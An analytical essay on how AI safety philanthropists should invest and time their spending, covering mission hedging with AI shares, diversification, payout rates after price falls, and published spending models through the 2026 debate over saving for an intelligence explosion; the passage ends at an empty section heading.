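### Mission hedging

An anti-smoking foundation might benefit from owning tobacco shares. If a tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, its shares rise and the foundation has more money to oppose the changes. If the company goes bankrupt, the foundation loses money but also needs less of it. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran named this strategy mission hedging. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), she said it gives foundations more money in "situations in which they need the money more".

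Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, worked out when the strategy pays. Write V for the value of an extra dollar and D for the return on AI shares minus the return on cash. Moving a little money from cash into shares does more good on average if

E[V] × E[D] + Cov(V, D) > 0.

The first term is the average value of a dollar times the shares' average advantage over cash. The second is the covariance, which is positive if the shares do best when money is most useful and negative if they do best when money is least useful.

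Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, extended the idea to AI and other causes, using the example of a climate foundation with $1 million. A diversified portfolio earns the foundation $50,000 a year. Fossil-fuel shares earn $10,000 if global warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, or $35,000 on average. But Hillebrandt assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. On average, the fossil-fuel profits then buy 3,050 years of healthy life and the diversified profits buy 2,750.

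That is a gain of 11 percent, but only because the foundation spends only its profits. If it spent the whole endowment, the same 300 extra years would be a gain of about 0.5 percent. The gain could be much larger with AI shares, whose returns vary far more than those in this example.

Hillebrandt also notes that a hedge can fail if the problem gets bad enough. Fossil-fuel shares might keep rising after it was too late to prevent severe warming, and shares in AI companies might rise sharply just before a catastrophe. Harris, in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, says that returns should be correlated with how much good a dollar can do, which is different from how bad the world is. If rapid AI progress made the world more dangerous but left safety researchers no time to respond, AI shares would make donors rich when their money could no longer help.

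It is also unclear how closely share prices follow AI progress. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, found a correlation of 0.17 between an index of semiconductor shares and AI systems' scores on standard tests. The correlation for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was almost as high, at 0.15. Dickens took 0.5 as a rough upper limit on the correlation for a carefully chosen hedge, and was 70 percent confident that AI safety donors should not move more money into one. Anthropic's shares, which were listed after this study, may follow AI progress more closely, but they have traded for only two weeks, which is too short a time to tell.

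In an earlier essay, *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, Dickens estimated that an ideal portfolio would have 5 to 20 percent in assets of this kind. Donors who have most of their money in one investment, as many of Anthropic's employees do, would do better to diversify first.

### The case for selling

Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, explains why a small donor can be wrong to simply choose the investment with the highest expected return, even if its grants are too small to affect the value of a dollar to its cause. When the donor's shares fall, other donors' shares have probably fallen too, leaving the cause short of money. Christiano imagines that everyone who cares about vegetarianism would go broke if McDonald's failed. Money for vegetarian causes would then be scarce, even though the problem had become smaller.

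Trammell concludes in *Against much financial risk tolerance* that donors without stakes in start-ups should invest especially cautiously, to balance the donors who have them. In a simplified example, a group of donors would ideally hold 60 percent of their combined wealth in ordinary shares and 40 percent in bonds. If start-ups are twice as risky as ordinary shares, the group gets the same risk from 30 percent in start-ups and 70 percent in bonds. Once some members' start-up stakes make up 30 percent of the group's wealth, everyone else should hold only bonds.

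AI safety funders' wealth is probably much more concentrated than in this example, so a donor who is free to sell can reduce the risk for the whole field, including donors whose shares are locked up.

Selling AI shares, however, could mean giving up large gains. In the discussion of *AI stocks could crash*, Todd (2024) considers a future in which AI companies grow from 5 percent of the stock market to more than half. Their shares would outperform the market as a whole by about ten times, so a donor who had switched to an index fund would miss more than 90 percent of the possible gains.

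### A two-state example

Whether those gains are worth pursuing depends on how much good the money would do. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that AI shares quadruple if it is fast but fall to 0.4 times their present price if it is slow. On average, they end at 2.2 times their present price.

A small donor has one dollar in these shares and could sell them for cash, which keeps its value. All other donors hold only AI shares, and the good a dollar does is inversely proportional to the field's total funds. A dollar that does one unit of good today will do 0.25 units if the shares quadruple in price and 2.5 units if they fall to 0.4 times their current price.

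| What the donor holds | Good done if AI is fast | Good done if AI is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in AI shares | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 | 1 |
| $1 in cash | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.375 |

Cash does 37.5 percent more good than the shares, even though keeping the shares leaves the donor with more than twice as much money on average. Roth Tran's formula gives the same answer. The shares' average advantage over cash is 1.2 and the average value of a dollar is 1.375, so their product is 1.65. Adding the covariance between them, −2.025, gives −0.375.

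So far, the need for safety work has been the same in both futures. If money is m times as needed when AI is fast, the averages become

shares: (m + 1) / 2

cash: (0.25m + 2.5) / 2

These are equal at m = 2, so the shares are better only if money is needed more than twice as much in the fast future. If the shares could rise a thousandfold instead of fourfold, this threshold would fall only to about 1.5, because the other donors would also become a thousand times richer.

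The diminishing-returns parameter, γ, matters much more. The example uses γ = 1 for the field as a whole. Total funds are ten times larger in the fast future, and the shares' gain of 3 is five times their possible loss of 0.6, so in general the shares are better only if m is above

10^γ / 5.

That is 0.63 at γ = 0.5 but 20 at γ = 2. A donor who thinks the field could use far more funding well should be much more willing to keep AI shares than one who thinks it would soon run out of good projects.

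Cash also becomes less attractive as more donors hold it. If the field holds a fraction x of its money in AI shares and the rest in cash, its total funds are multiplied by 1 + 3x in the fast future and by 1 − 0.6x in the slow one. The next table gives the value of x at which a small donor would no longer gain by switching between cash and AI shares.

| Need for money if AI is fast, compared with slow | Best share of the field's money in AI companies, γ = 1 | Same, γ = 2 |
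|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 15% |
| The same | 67% | 28% |
| Twice | 100% | 44% |
| Five times | 100% | 67% |

If even a modest part of the Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes reaches AI safety, the field will have far more than two-thirds of its money in AI companies. Donors who can sell their shares should then do so, unless the need for money would be about twice as great in the fast future or γ is well below 1.

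### Is money twice as needed when AI moves fast?

Dickens compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. If transformative AI is far away, somebody else will probably draw any given idea in time, so paying for it now makes little difference. Dickens therefore treats the value of research as inversely proportional to the time left. If the fast future left half as much time, money would then be needed twice as much, which is exactly the break-even point at γ = 1.

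In another of Dickens's models, research builds on itself until transformative AI arrives. If AI arrives quickly, money has less time to produce useful results, and Dickens could find no reasonable numbers that favored mission hedging. Money could also arrive too late to help. If there were an even chance of that in the fast future, the need for money would have to be four times as great when it did arrive in time.

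These assumptions can easily reverse the conclusion. In the comments on Hillebrandt's essay, one reader estimated that a portfolio of AI shares was worth an extra 2 percent a year to a donor worried about short timelines. Another reader adjusted for the portfolio's higher volatility and got −1.1 percent, then raised this to 24 percent by assuming that money would be 100 times as valuable under short timelines, instead of 10 times. Trammell concludes that mission hedging could justify either more risk or less.

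A donor who keeps AI shares as a hedge needs to be ready to spend very quickly. Suppose a fund of 100 grows to 400 and its grants will matter for only two more years. At a 5 percent payout rate, it would spend 20 in the first year and 19 in the second, or 39 in total. A fund that had kept its 100 in cash and spent 50 each year would have given away more than twice as much.

The two-state example also helps a donor decide whether to give now. With equal need in both futures, a dollar given today does one unit of good, the same as a dollar kept in shares. If there is a 20 percent chance that grants stop mattering before the outcome is known, the dollar in shares does 0.8 units of good on average, while a dollar in cash does 1.1. A donor who can't or won't diversify should therefore give immediately if possible. A donor who can sell has some reason to keep part of the proceeds for a future in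 which other donors have lost most of their money.

### What a price fall should do to spending

When a fund's shares halve in value, its budget should usually fall by about half. Whether the payout rate should also change depends on why the shares fell. If investors have learned that AI is progressing more slowly, the funder probably has more time and should lower the rate. If investors have only become less willing to pay high prices, the fall isn't evidence about when the money will be needed, so the rate should stay the same.

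Todd estimates that a 50 percent fall in AI shares might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years. If a funder's median estimate of the time left rose from five years to seven, the hazard rate would drop from 14 to 10 percent, and so would the payout rate at γ = 1. A fund with 100 in AI shares that had planned to spend 13.9 would spend 5.0 after the fall, or 6.9 if it treated the fall as a market correction and kept its estimate at five years.

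AI shares can fall sharply even while AI keeps improving. Todd notes that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 60 percent of its value in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher interest rates, a recession or disappointing revenue could each cause a crash. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that even executives optimistic about AI, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, acknowledged a bubble.

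Technical progress can also make share prices fall. In January 2025, technology shares dropped after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. *DeepSeek shatters beliefs about the cost of AI, leaving US tech giants reeling* (Davern and Pinnuck) says that such a crash could be an irrational panic or a correct response to new information. Neither would be a reason for a safety funder to expect more time, and cheaper AI might well mean less time.

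A crash could eventually slow AI by making it harder for companies to raise money. But a comment on Todd's newsletter points out that past investment has already paid for much of the coming growth in computing power, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. A funder with a five-year horizon would still face nearly the same risk in the first two years.

### Telling a slowdown from a correction

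When AI shares fall, a funder can start by checking what else fell. If AI shares usually move twice as much as the market and the market has dropped 20 percent, the market's drop is enough to explain a 40 percent fall in AI shares. If Anthropic's shares fall while its competitors' rise, Anthropic has probably lost ground to them, which is weak evidence about AI as a whole. A fall across AI companies but not other industries is better evidence of a slowdown in AI, though it could also mean that investors expect lower profits from the same technology.

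The funder should then look at AI progress directly, using test results, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and new timeline forecasts. The following calculation shows how much each kind of evidence might matter. The individual probabilities are illustrative, but their total, a roughly 15 percent yearly chance of shares halving, is what Todd inferred for Nvidia from option prices in 2024.

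Say a slowdown has a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year and would double the median time left from five years to ten. Shares have a 50 percent chance of halving if there is a slowdown and an 11 percent chance if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a slowdown after the shares halve is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.11) = 34 percent.

Suppose also that direct measures of AI progress are right 80 percent of the time. With γ = 1, the payout rate is one divided by the average number of years left.

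| What the funder knows | Chance of a slowdown | Payout rate | Budget, from a fund that began at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 10% | 12.6% | 12.6 |
| Shares have halved | 34% | 10.4% | 5.2 |
| Shares have halved, but AI progress looks steady | 11% | 12.5% | 6.2 |
| Shares have halved, and AI progress looks slower | 67% | 8.3% | 4.2 |

One reassuring set of results nearly cancels the evidence from the share price. The funder cuts spending mostly because it has lost wealth, whatever it concludes about timelines.

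Real prices may be even weaker evidence than this. At a correlation of 0.2, about what Dickens found, share prices account for only 4 percent of the variation in AI progress, and even at 0.5 they would account for only 25 percent. Subtracting the market's movement may not help. When Dickens did this for a wide range of industries, the average correlation between their revenue and their share returns fell from 0.21 to 0.04. The method can identify some falls in share prices that have little to do with AI, but it cannot reliably confirm a slowdown in AI progress. A funder should adjust its budget to its new wealth promptly and wait for direct evidence before changing its timelines.

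A donor that sold its shares before the crash has a reason to spend more, because other donors have less to give and good research groups may be about to close. If those groups would be hard to rebuild, the donor should raise its payout rate for a year or two, even if timelines have become somewhat longer.

### Obstacles to selling and spending

During a lock-up, the payout rate from the shares is zero, however urgent the donor thinks the problem is. At a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, there is an 18 percent chance that the money becomes useless during a one-year lock-up. This is a reason to spend other assets first and to have grants ready when the lock-up ends.

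Taxes make selling less attractive, but in the two-state example with equal need, selling is still better if tax takes less than 27 percent of the proceeds. American donors can usually avoid capital gains tax by giving the shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, which can then sell them. A three-for-one match from an employer quadruples a gift, so it can easily matter more than the choice between shares and cash. Once the donor has received the match, it is a reason to delay grants only if its terms require a delay.

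Donors can also get around a lock-up by trading with each other. Manifund (2025), a charitable funding platform, proposed a swap in which an Anthropic employee, Alice, would donate $25,000 of shares, which a match would bring to $100,000. Another donor, Dave, would exchange $100,000 in cash for the shares. Alice could then fund a research training program immediately, and Dave could give away the proceeds of the shares after a stock-market listing. Manifund reported that Anthropic was not very interested at the time.

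Such a swap would raise Alice's payout rate, but total giving would rise only if Dave had been planning to save the cash. It also wouldn't make AI safety donors as a group less dependent on Anthropic, unless Dave normally gave to other causes. Dave would have gained a lot from the swap, since the proposal valued Anthropic at $60 billion and the company is now worth roughly $1.5 trillion.

Owning the shares can also distort a donor's judgment. Readers of Todd's essay argued that people who expect to get rich from AI companies have a motive to believe there is plenty of time left, because that belief lets them hold the shares for further gains. A donor-advised fund removes the personal profit, but one reader replied that the prospect of giving away a billion dollars would still tempt donors. At γ = 1, a donor who talked themselves into a median timeline of ten years instead of five would halve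 their payout rate. Donors can reduce this risk by taking their timelines from people who don't own the shares and by setting a sales schedule before the price moves.

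## Published models of AI safety spending

A few researchers have modeled how fast AI safety funders should spend. The best-known models date from 2020 to 2022, when common forecasts put artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2040 or 2050 and today's AI fortunes barely existed. The spending rates the models recommend, which range from zero to 35 percent a year, are out of date, but their assumptions still matter because they explain most of the disagreement between the models.

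### Trammell: waiting while others spend

Merton's formula applies to a funder acting alone. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) asked what a patient donor should do when less patient donors support the same cause, and he developed the answer in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021). In the model, funders have different discount rates. Each has a fixed budget, cares about the total that everyone spends on the cause, and chooses only when to spend.

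In the simplest version, the less patient funder pays for everything up to some date, while the patient funder saves all its money to pay for everything after it. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* explains this by the funders' different standards. The patient funder will pay only for excellent projects, and the less patient funder already pays for those along with some weaker ones. While the less patient funder still has money, a grant from the patient funder would replace one that was coming anyway.

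The handover date is easy to work out if γ is 1 and both funders fix their plans at the start. An extra dollar is then worth one divided by total spending. A funder with discount rate δ, earning a return r, is indifferent between two dates only if total spending grows at r − δ between them. Since the funders have different discount rates, they can't both be indifferent, so they never spend at the same time. Total spending can't jump at the handover either, because one of them would gain by moving money across it. If the impatient funder has a budget B₁ and a discount rate δ₁, and the patient one has B₂ and δ₂, the patient funder waits for

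T = ln(1 + B₁δ₁ / B₂δ₂) / δ₁ years.

| Patient funder's budget | Discount rates of 1% and 5% | The same, plus a 20% hazard rate for both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the other's | 36 years | 3 years |
| A tenth of the other's | 79 years | 10 years |

With the hazard rate, the small patient funder would probably never make a grant, because the period in which grants matter has only a one-in-eight chance of lasting ten years. Waiting is still its best plan. If investments return 5 percent, the other funder's yearly spending would have fallen by 87 percent after ten years, and money would be needed so badly that saving a dollar until then does about 50 percent more expected good than giving it now.

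Trammell finds that this advantage typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks. A law requiring a minimum yearly payout would therefore greatly harm a small patient funder. The impatient funder has the advantage of moving first, so it can spend quickly and leave the later years to the patient funder.

Donors who disagree about AI timelines are in much the same position as donors who differ in patience. Donors with long timelines have a lower hazard rate, so in this model they should save while donors with short timelines spend. But this argument holds only if the impatient funder is already paying for the best projects. Coefficient Giving says it lacks the staff to make all the grants it wants to, so a small donor who finds a good project today may well add to total spending.

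### Dickens in 2021: enough research before AGI

Dickens built a model in 2021 to check whether shorter timelines call for faster spending. In the model, a single funder decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, all goes well, and otherwise everyone dies. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough.

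Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, in which a value above twice the median is as likely as one below half of it, and very high values remain possible. A funder whose median estimate is 30 years until AGI would still assign a non-negligible probability to it taking 100 years.

| Median time until AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
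| About 30 years | Rises to 3% a year near the median date, then falls |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines justified faster spending, but the rate never went above 5 percent. These yearly rates are a decade's spending divided by ten, so 3 percent a year means spending 30 percent of the capital over ten years. A fund that pays out a constant share of its current value would need a rate of 3.5 percent a year to spend that much.

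The assumption that money is still useful after AGI lowers the spending rate more than any other. If AGI goes well, the funder's score is the logarithm of its remaining capital. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens changed this because a funder with no other use for its money would obviously spend heavily on safety. He considered the link between timelines and spending more convincing if it holds when the money has a competing use. One reader objected that leftover capital should hardly count compared with whether humanity survives.

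The logarithm also makes the answer depend on the unit of money, because extinction counts as zero, as Dickens describes the scoring. If a funder has $1 billion left and counts it in dollars, the score is 20.7, and halving the money lowers it by 3 percent. In millions of dollars, the score is 6.9, and halving the money lowers it by 10 percent. A funder counting in millions would therefore give up less money for the same gain in safety.

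Two other assumptions favor waiting. In the model, the funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so it never has to start early to give a laboratory time to hire. The distribution of possible dates also has a long tail, which gives the funder a reason to keep money for the next century. When a reader asked about researchers' time instead of money, Dickens assumed a 20 percent yearly return on recruiting and training. With a median date of 2050, the model then implied that the field should only build capacity until 2050.

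### Cook and Corlouer: research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, dropped the all-or-nothing threshold and let the funder build up useful things over time. One funder controls all the money for AI safety and keeps track of three stocks:

- Money, M, starts at $4 billion. It grows by 20 percent a year at first, partly through new donors, and by 8.5 percent later.
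- Research, R, includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. It loses 3 percent of its value a year.
- Influence, I, is the funder's control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or government policy. Half of it is gone in 2.8 years.

If the funder spends a on research and b on influence each year, the central inputs give

change in M = rM − a − b

change in R = a^0.3 − 0.03R

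change in I = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The exponent 0.3 means that doubling research spending produces only 23 percent more research. The factor c is how much influence a given amount of money buys compared with 2015. It falls to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually to 0.02, as more people compete for AI companies' attention.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Extra preparedness helps little at the bottom of the curve, a lot in the middle and little again at the top. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance of success, weighing each possible arrival date by its probability and discounting by 2 percent a year. These are the average spending rates for 2022 to 2030:

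| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row gives ranges because Cook and Corlouer report slightly different figures in different places. They estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3 percent a year. The best schedule raised the chance of success by 39 percent (not percentage points) compared with spending a steady 4 percent a year in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median.

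Difficulty has opposite effects at the two ends of the table, probably because of the S-curve. If safety is hard and AGI is close, the funder has to spend fast to reach the steep part of the curve at all, but if AGI is far off, the funder can first save enough to reach it. A funder with ten times as much money should also spend a much larger share of it, because the steep part is already within reach.

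Merton's rule gives a rough check on these rates. The exponent of 0.3 corresponds to γ = 0.7. With a 2030 median, a return of 8.5 percent and the same 2 percent discount, the rule gives a payout of about 12 percent, less than half the rate in the table. Part of the difference comes from the S-curve and part from the rising price of influence. The rising price works like an extra hazard rate because the same money buys less each year.

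Cook chose the model's roughly 40 inputs and reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The best spending rate rose both when research became cheaper as the field grew and when it became more expensive, a result that remained unexplained. The starting money was a share of a total that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after publication. In the main model, money grows smoothly, without drawdowns.

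### Fire alarms and crunch time

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and can quickly spend part of its remaining money. Being able to spend 10 percent of that money over six months raised the chance of success by 36 percent, and being able to spend 20 percent over a year raised it by 56 percent.

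A second model treats money, skills and trust as one stock of capacity that grows 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent later. The funder can let this capacity grow or "crunch", which means using it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date, such as applying safety methods to current AI systems. With a 2030 median, the funder should crunch 5 to 10 percent of its capacity a year. With later medians, it should crunch at most about 3 percent for now.

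In every version, the heaviest crunch comes after the most likely date for AGI. This follows from the assumptions, because if capacity grows by 20 percent a year while the chance of AGI arriving falls by only 5 percent a year, a funder can do more by waiting past that date. One reader wondered whether the result was a sign that the model had gone wrong, and it does depend heavily on growth continuing at that pace.

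In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that randomly drew nearly all of the main model's inputs and allowed investments to lose money. The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterward. A fixed rate has to suit both a world where AGI comes in 2028 and one where it comes in 2080, so it will be lower than the best rate for a funder who expects AGI soon. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

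### Trammell's criticism

Trammell thought the general approach was right for someone who controlled the whole AI safety budget, but that the mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake was that the value of spending after the fire alarm relative to spending before it depended on the unit used to measure money.

The problem comes from using different exponents. Before the alarm, research spending of x produces x^0.3 units of research a year. Cook and Corlouer expected money to be much less useful afterward and lowered the exponent to 0.05. Here is what $100 million a year buys, leaving out the effect of existing research:

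| Unit of money | Value of x | Research before the alarm | Research after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 100,000,000 | 251 | 2.5 |
| Millions of dollars | 100 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The same spending is a hundred times as productive before the alarm as after it if the funder measures it in dollars, but less productive before the alarm if the funder measures it in billions of dollars.

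Cook replied that the main results included no spending after an alarm. The model also measures money in millions and starts with thousands of millions, so a lower exponent at least makes spending less productive, as intended. Cook planned to remove the problem in a later version by using the same exponent throughout and multiplying the output after the alarm by a constant.

The reply answers the objection to the 5 to 35 percent range, but the gains of 36 and 56 percent from a fire alarm still depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. The objection should not apply to the random simulation, because it used the same returns before and after the alarm.

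Trammell's other objection, which applies to all the results, is that a donor who controls only part of the money has to predict how the others will react. This makes the problem a game, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as a modeler adds detail. Cook thought that treating the funders as one big funder was a fair approximation because people who fund AI safety share a goal. This assumption was more plausible in 2022, when a few donors supplied most of the money, than it will be once thousands of Anthropic employees can give.

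Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out safety work the funder doesn't pay for, such as work at universities. If outsiders do a great deal of this work, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters.

### Later re-runs and a simpler rule

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) reran the model to estimate how much planning around the wrong forecast would reduce a funder's chance of success. The two forecasts compared had medians of 2027 and 2039. In the medium-difficulty case, a funder who had planned for 2039 and then became sure of the shorter timeline could raise its chance of success by 35 to 40 percent by switching schedules. Switching in the other direction raised it by about 20 percent. A change of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence in either forecast made almost no difference,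 so a board has little reason to revise its budget after every small shift in timelines.

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) returned to the subject with a much simpler model, this time to answer a personal question about how fast to empty a donor-advised fund. The model assumes that money stops mattering at the singularity, when AI transforms the world, and that the ideal is to give an equal amount every year until then. If the singularity were certain to come in five years, the donor would give 20 percent of the starting fund each year, and if it were certain to come in ten, 10 percent. A donor who finds the two equally likely puts half the money into each plan, and so gives 15 percent of the starting fund a year for five years and 5 percent a year for the next five.

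If the possible dates are spread around a median seven years away, the first year's gift is about 20 percent of the starting fund, and later gifts shrink. Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation.

The rule is less cautious than it seems, because splitting the fund into separate plans leaves very little for a long future. In the five-or-ten-year example, a donor with γ = 1 and no investment return should start by giving 13 percent, close to the rule's 15. But if the possibilities are five years and fifty, a donor following the rule gives 11 percent a year for the first five years and 1 percent a year after that, while the best plan at γ = 1 starts at 3.6 percent and falls only to 1.8. The rule therefore suits a donor with a γ well below 1.

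One commenter wanted the model to include investment returns and suggested 50 to 100 percent a year for funds that bet on AI. Dickens, who usually assumes 5 percent after inflation, replied that shares that have done especially well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterward. Under a rule of equal yearly gifts, higher returns would mean faster giving. Over a known horizon of seven years, each gift would be 14 percent of the starting fund with no return, 16 percent with a 5 percent return and 35 percent with a 50 percent return. Equal gifts require the donor to spend expected gains in advance, which would be reckless with volatile shares.

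### Why similar timelines give different rates

Dickens's 2021 model gives a spending rate of 5 percent a year when the median is ten years, while Cook and Corlouer's gives 25 to 35 percent when the median is eight. The next table compares their assumptions with Trammell's.

| | Trammell | Dickens (2021) | Cook and Corlouer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Several funders | One funder | One funder |
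| Horizon | No end date | 200 years | To 2100 |
| Growth of savings | Investment returns only | Investment returns only | 20% a year, falling to 8.5%, including new donors |
| Diminishing returns | Extra spending in any year is worth less | Research helps only if it reaches an unknown threshold | Exponents of 0.3 and 0.2, then an S-curve |
| Value of money after AGI | AGI is not in the model | Logarithm of what is left | None |

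The value of money after AGI probably explains most of the gap, since Dickens's rates rose sharply without it. The rest comes from the models' different assumptions about waiting to spend. Dickens's 2021 model assumes that research costs the same in 2045 as today and that the funder can buy it all at once. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence gets more expensive every year, and a sudden burst of research spending is wasteful because each doubling of spending adds little.

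Trammell's patient funder has a different reason for spending nothing, since other donors are already paying. The optimal rate in the model can be zero for one donor even when the rate for all donors together is high.

### What 2026 inputs would change

Timelines have shortened since these models were published. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent forecasting methods have moved toward earlier dates and that the range of estimates has narrowed. In Dickens's 2021 model, moving the median from 2050 to the mid-2030s raises the spending rate only from 3 to 5 percent. Cook and Corlouer's rates would change more. A 2030 median was eight years away when they wrote and is now about four, which doubles the Merton's-rule estimate from 12 to 24 percent.

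The amount of money has changed even more. Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets for all causes, and Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the figure at perhaps $400 billion. If a tenth went to AI safety, the field would have nine or ten times the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed, and the optimal spending rate in their model would be much higher. The shortage of grantmaking staff is a reason to spend more slowly, because it makes the returns to extra spending diminish faster, and Cook and Corlouer found that the optimal rate is lower when that happens.

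For Trammell's patient donor, new money weakens the case for waiting. The original argument relies on other funders running down fixed budgets, but Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants have grown about sixfold in two years. Suppose savings grow by a factor A while the field's yearly spending grows by a factor G, and S is the chance that grants still matter at the end. Waiting is then better only if

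A × S > G^γ.

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that investments in AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times their value. With a tenfold return over five years and a 20 percent annual hazard rate, A × S is 3.7. If the field's spending grows sixfold over those five years, the right-hand side is 6 at γ = 1, so giving now is better, and 2.4 at γ = 0.5, so waiting is better. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* predicts that philanthropic funding will grow faster than AI investments. In that case, giving now is better whenever γ is 1 or more.

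Opinions about the value of money after AGI have diverged. In a discussion under *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), Cook guessed that capital would probably be useless after AGI and favored more aggressive giving. Forethought argues that AGI is not a deadline and that funders should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Incorporating Forethought's view into Cook and Corlouer's model would lower its spending rates, perhaps by a lot, because the model treats money left at the end as worthless.

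Late money would also be more useful if AI systems made safety research cheaper. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related choice, in which an AI developer can pause to put its computing power into safety research. Delaying the pause helps only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded. In one test, the developer's research productivity tripled over the period, but the best starting date didn't change. By Cook and Corlouer's estimates, research done now would keep 89 percent of its value after four years, so a donor would lose little by paying for it early.

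## The 2026 dispute over saving for an intelligence explosion

In July 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might accelerate, argued for saving on a podcast from Forethought, the research group where they both work. They want donors to hold most of their money for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems speed up AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Manifund published a reply eight days later.

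### The case for saving

MacAskill and Davidson start from the view that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and they think market prices don't yet reflect this. The implied yearly return depends on how long the growth takes.

| Time taken | Yearly return for 10 times | Yearly return for 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2029 (3.4 years) | 97% | 287% |
| 5 years | 58% | 151% |
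| 10 years | 26% | 58% |

A commenter on Dickens's 2026 essay gave a reason to expect growth on this scale. If AI, robotics and chips make up 3 percent of the world's capital today and come to make up nearly all of it, their value relative to everything else will rise about 30-fold. Today's shareholders would get less, because new companies would take part of the gain and existing ones would issue more shares. Dickens replied that other investors can see the same trend, so a donor needs a specific reason to think prices don't already include it.

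MacAskill and Davidson also reject the idea that AGI is a deadline for giving. Once AI systems can fully replace human workers, a charity could expand almost immediately instead of waiting to hire and train people. Donors could have AI systems work on computer security, defenses against biological attacks, or neglected subjects such as population ethics. Large institutions would be slow to adapt to cheap intellectual work, so MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who move faster.

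They acknowledged that new donors might crowd out the saved money, that a richer world might offer worse opportunities, and that a donor's values could drift over a long wait. They suggested that donors could guard against drift by irrevocably giving their funds to independent foundations bound by a constitution. MacAskill returned to the idea in October with Mia Taylor, another Forethought researcher, in an episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* that also covered donors' reasons for hesitating. Even with a written purpose, a foundation depends on people willing to follow it, as Irene Diamond found with her foundation's first board.

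### Five percent or half

In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund proposes 30 to 50 percent. The 5 percent figure may be provisional, since Forethought's list of MacAskill's articles showed no paper on the subject in late November.

These percentages cover about 3.4 years, from August 2026 to the end of 2029. To turn them into payout rates, suppose that "budget" means the donor's whole philanthropic fund, that the fund doesn't grow, and that the donor spends the same share of what remains each year. If p is the share given by the end, the yearly payout rate is

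1 − (1 − p)^(1/3.4).

| Given by the end of 2029 | Yearly payout rate | Years of useful grants that would justify this rate | Fund at the end of 2029 if investments grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | about 66 | 9.8 times today's |
| 30% | 10% | about 10 | 8.8 times today's |
| 50% | 18% | about 5 | 8.0 times today's |

The third column uses the earlier rule for a fund whose leftover money keeps some value, with γ = 1, no investment return and no time preference. A donor who expects AGI in five years would pay out 1.5 percent only if the money left when it arrived were worth another 61 years of grants. That rate is also below the legal minimum for a private foundation.

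The last column allows for growth and assumes the donor gives equal sums each year that add up to the stated share of today's fund. If MacAskill is right about returns, a donor who follows Manifund's higher figure will still enter 2030 with eight times its present wealth, only 18 percent less than a donor who follows MacAskill's. With high returns, each dollar granted early means many fewer dollars to grant later, but the donor still has plenty left.

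### What other donors will do

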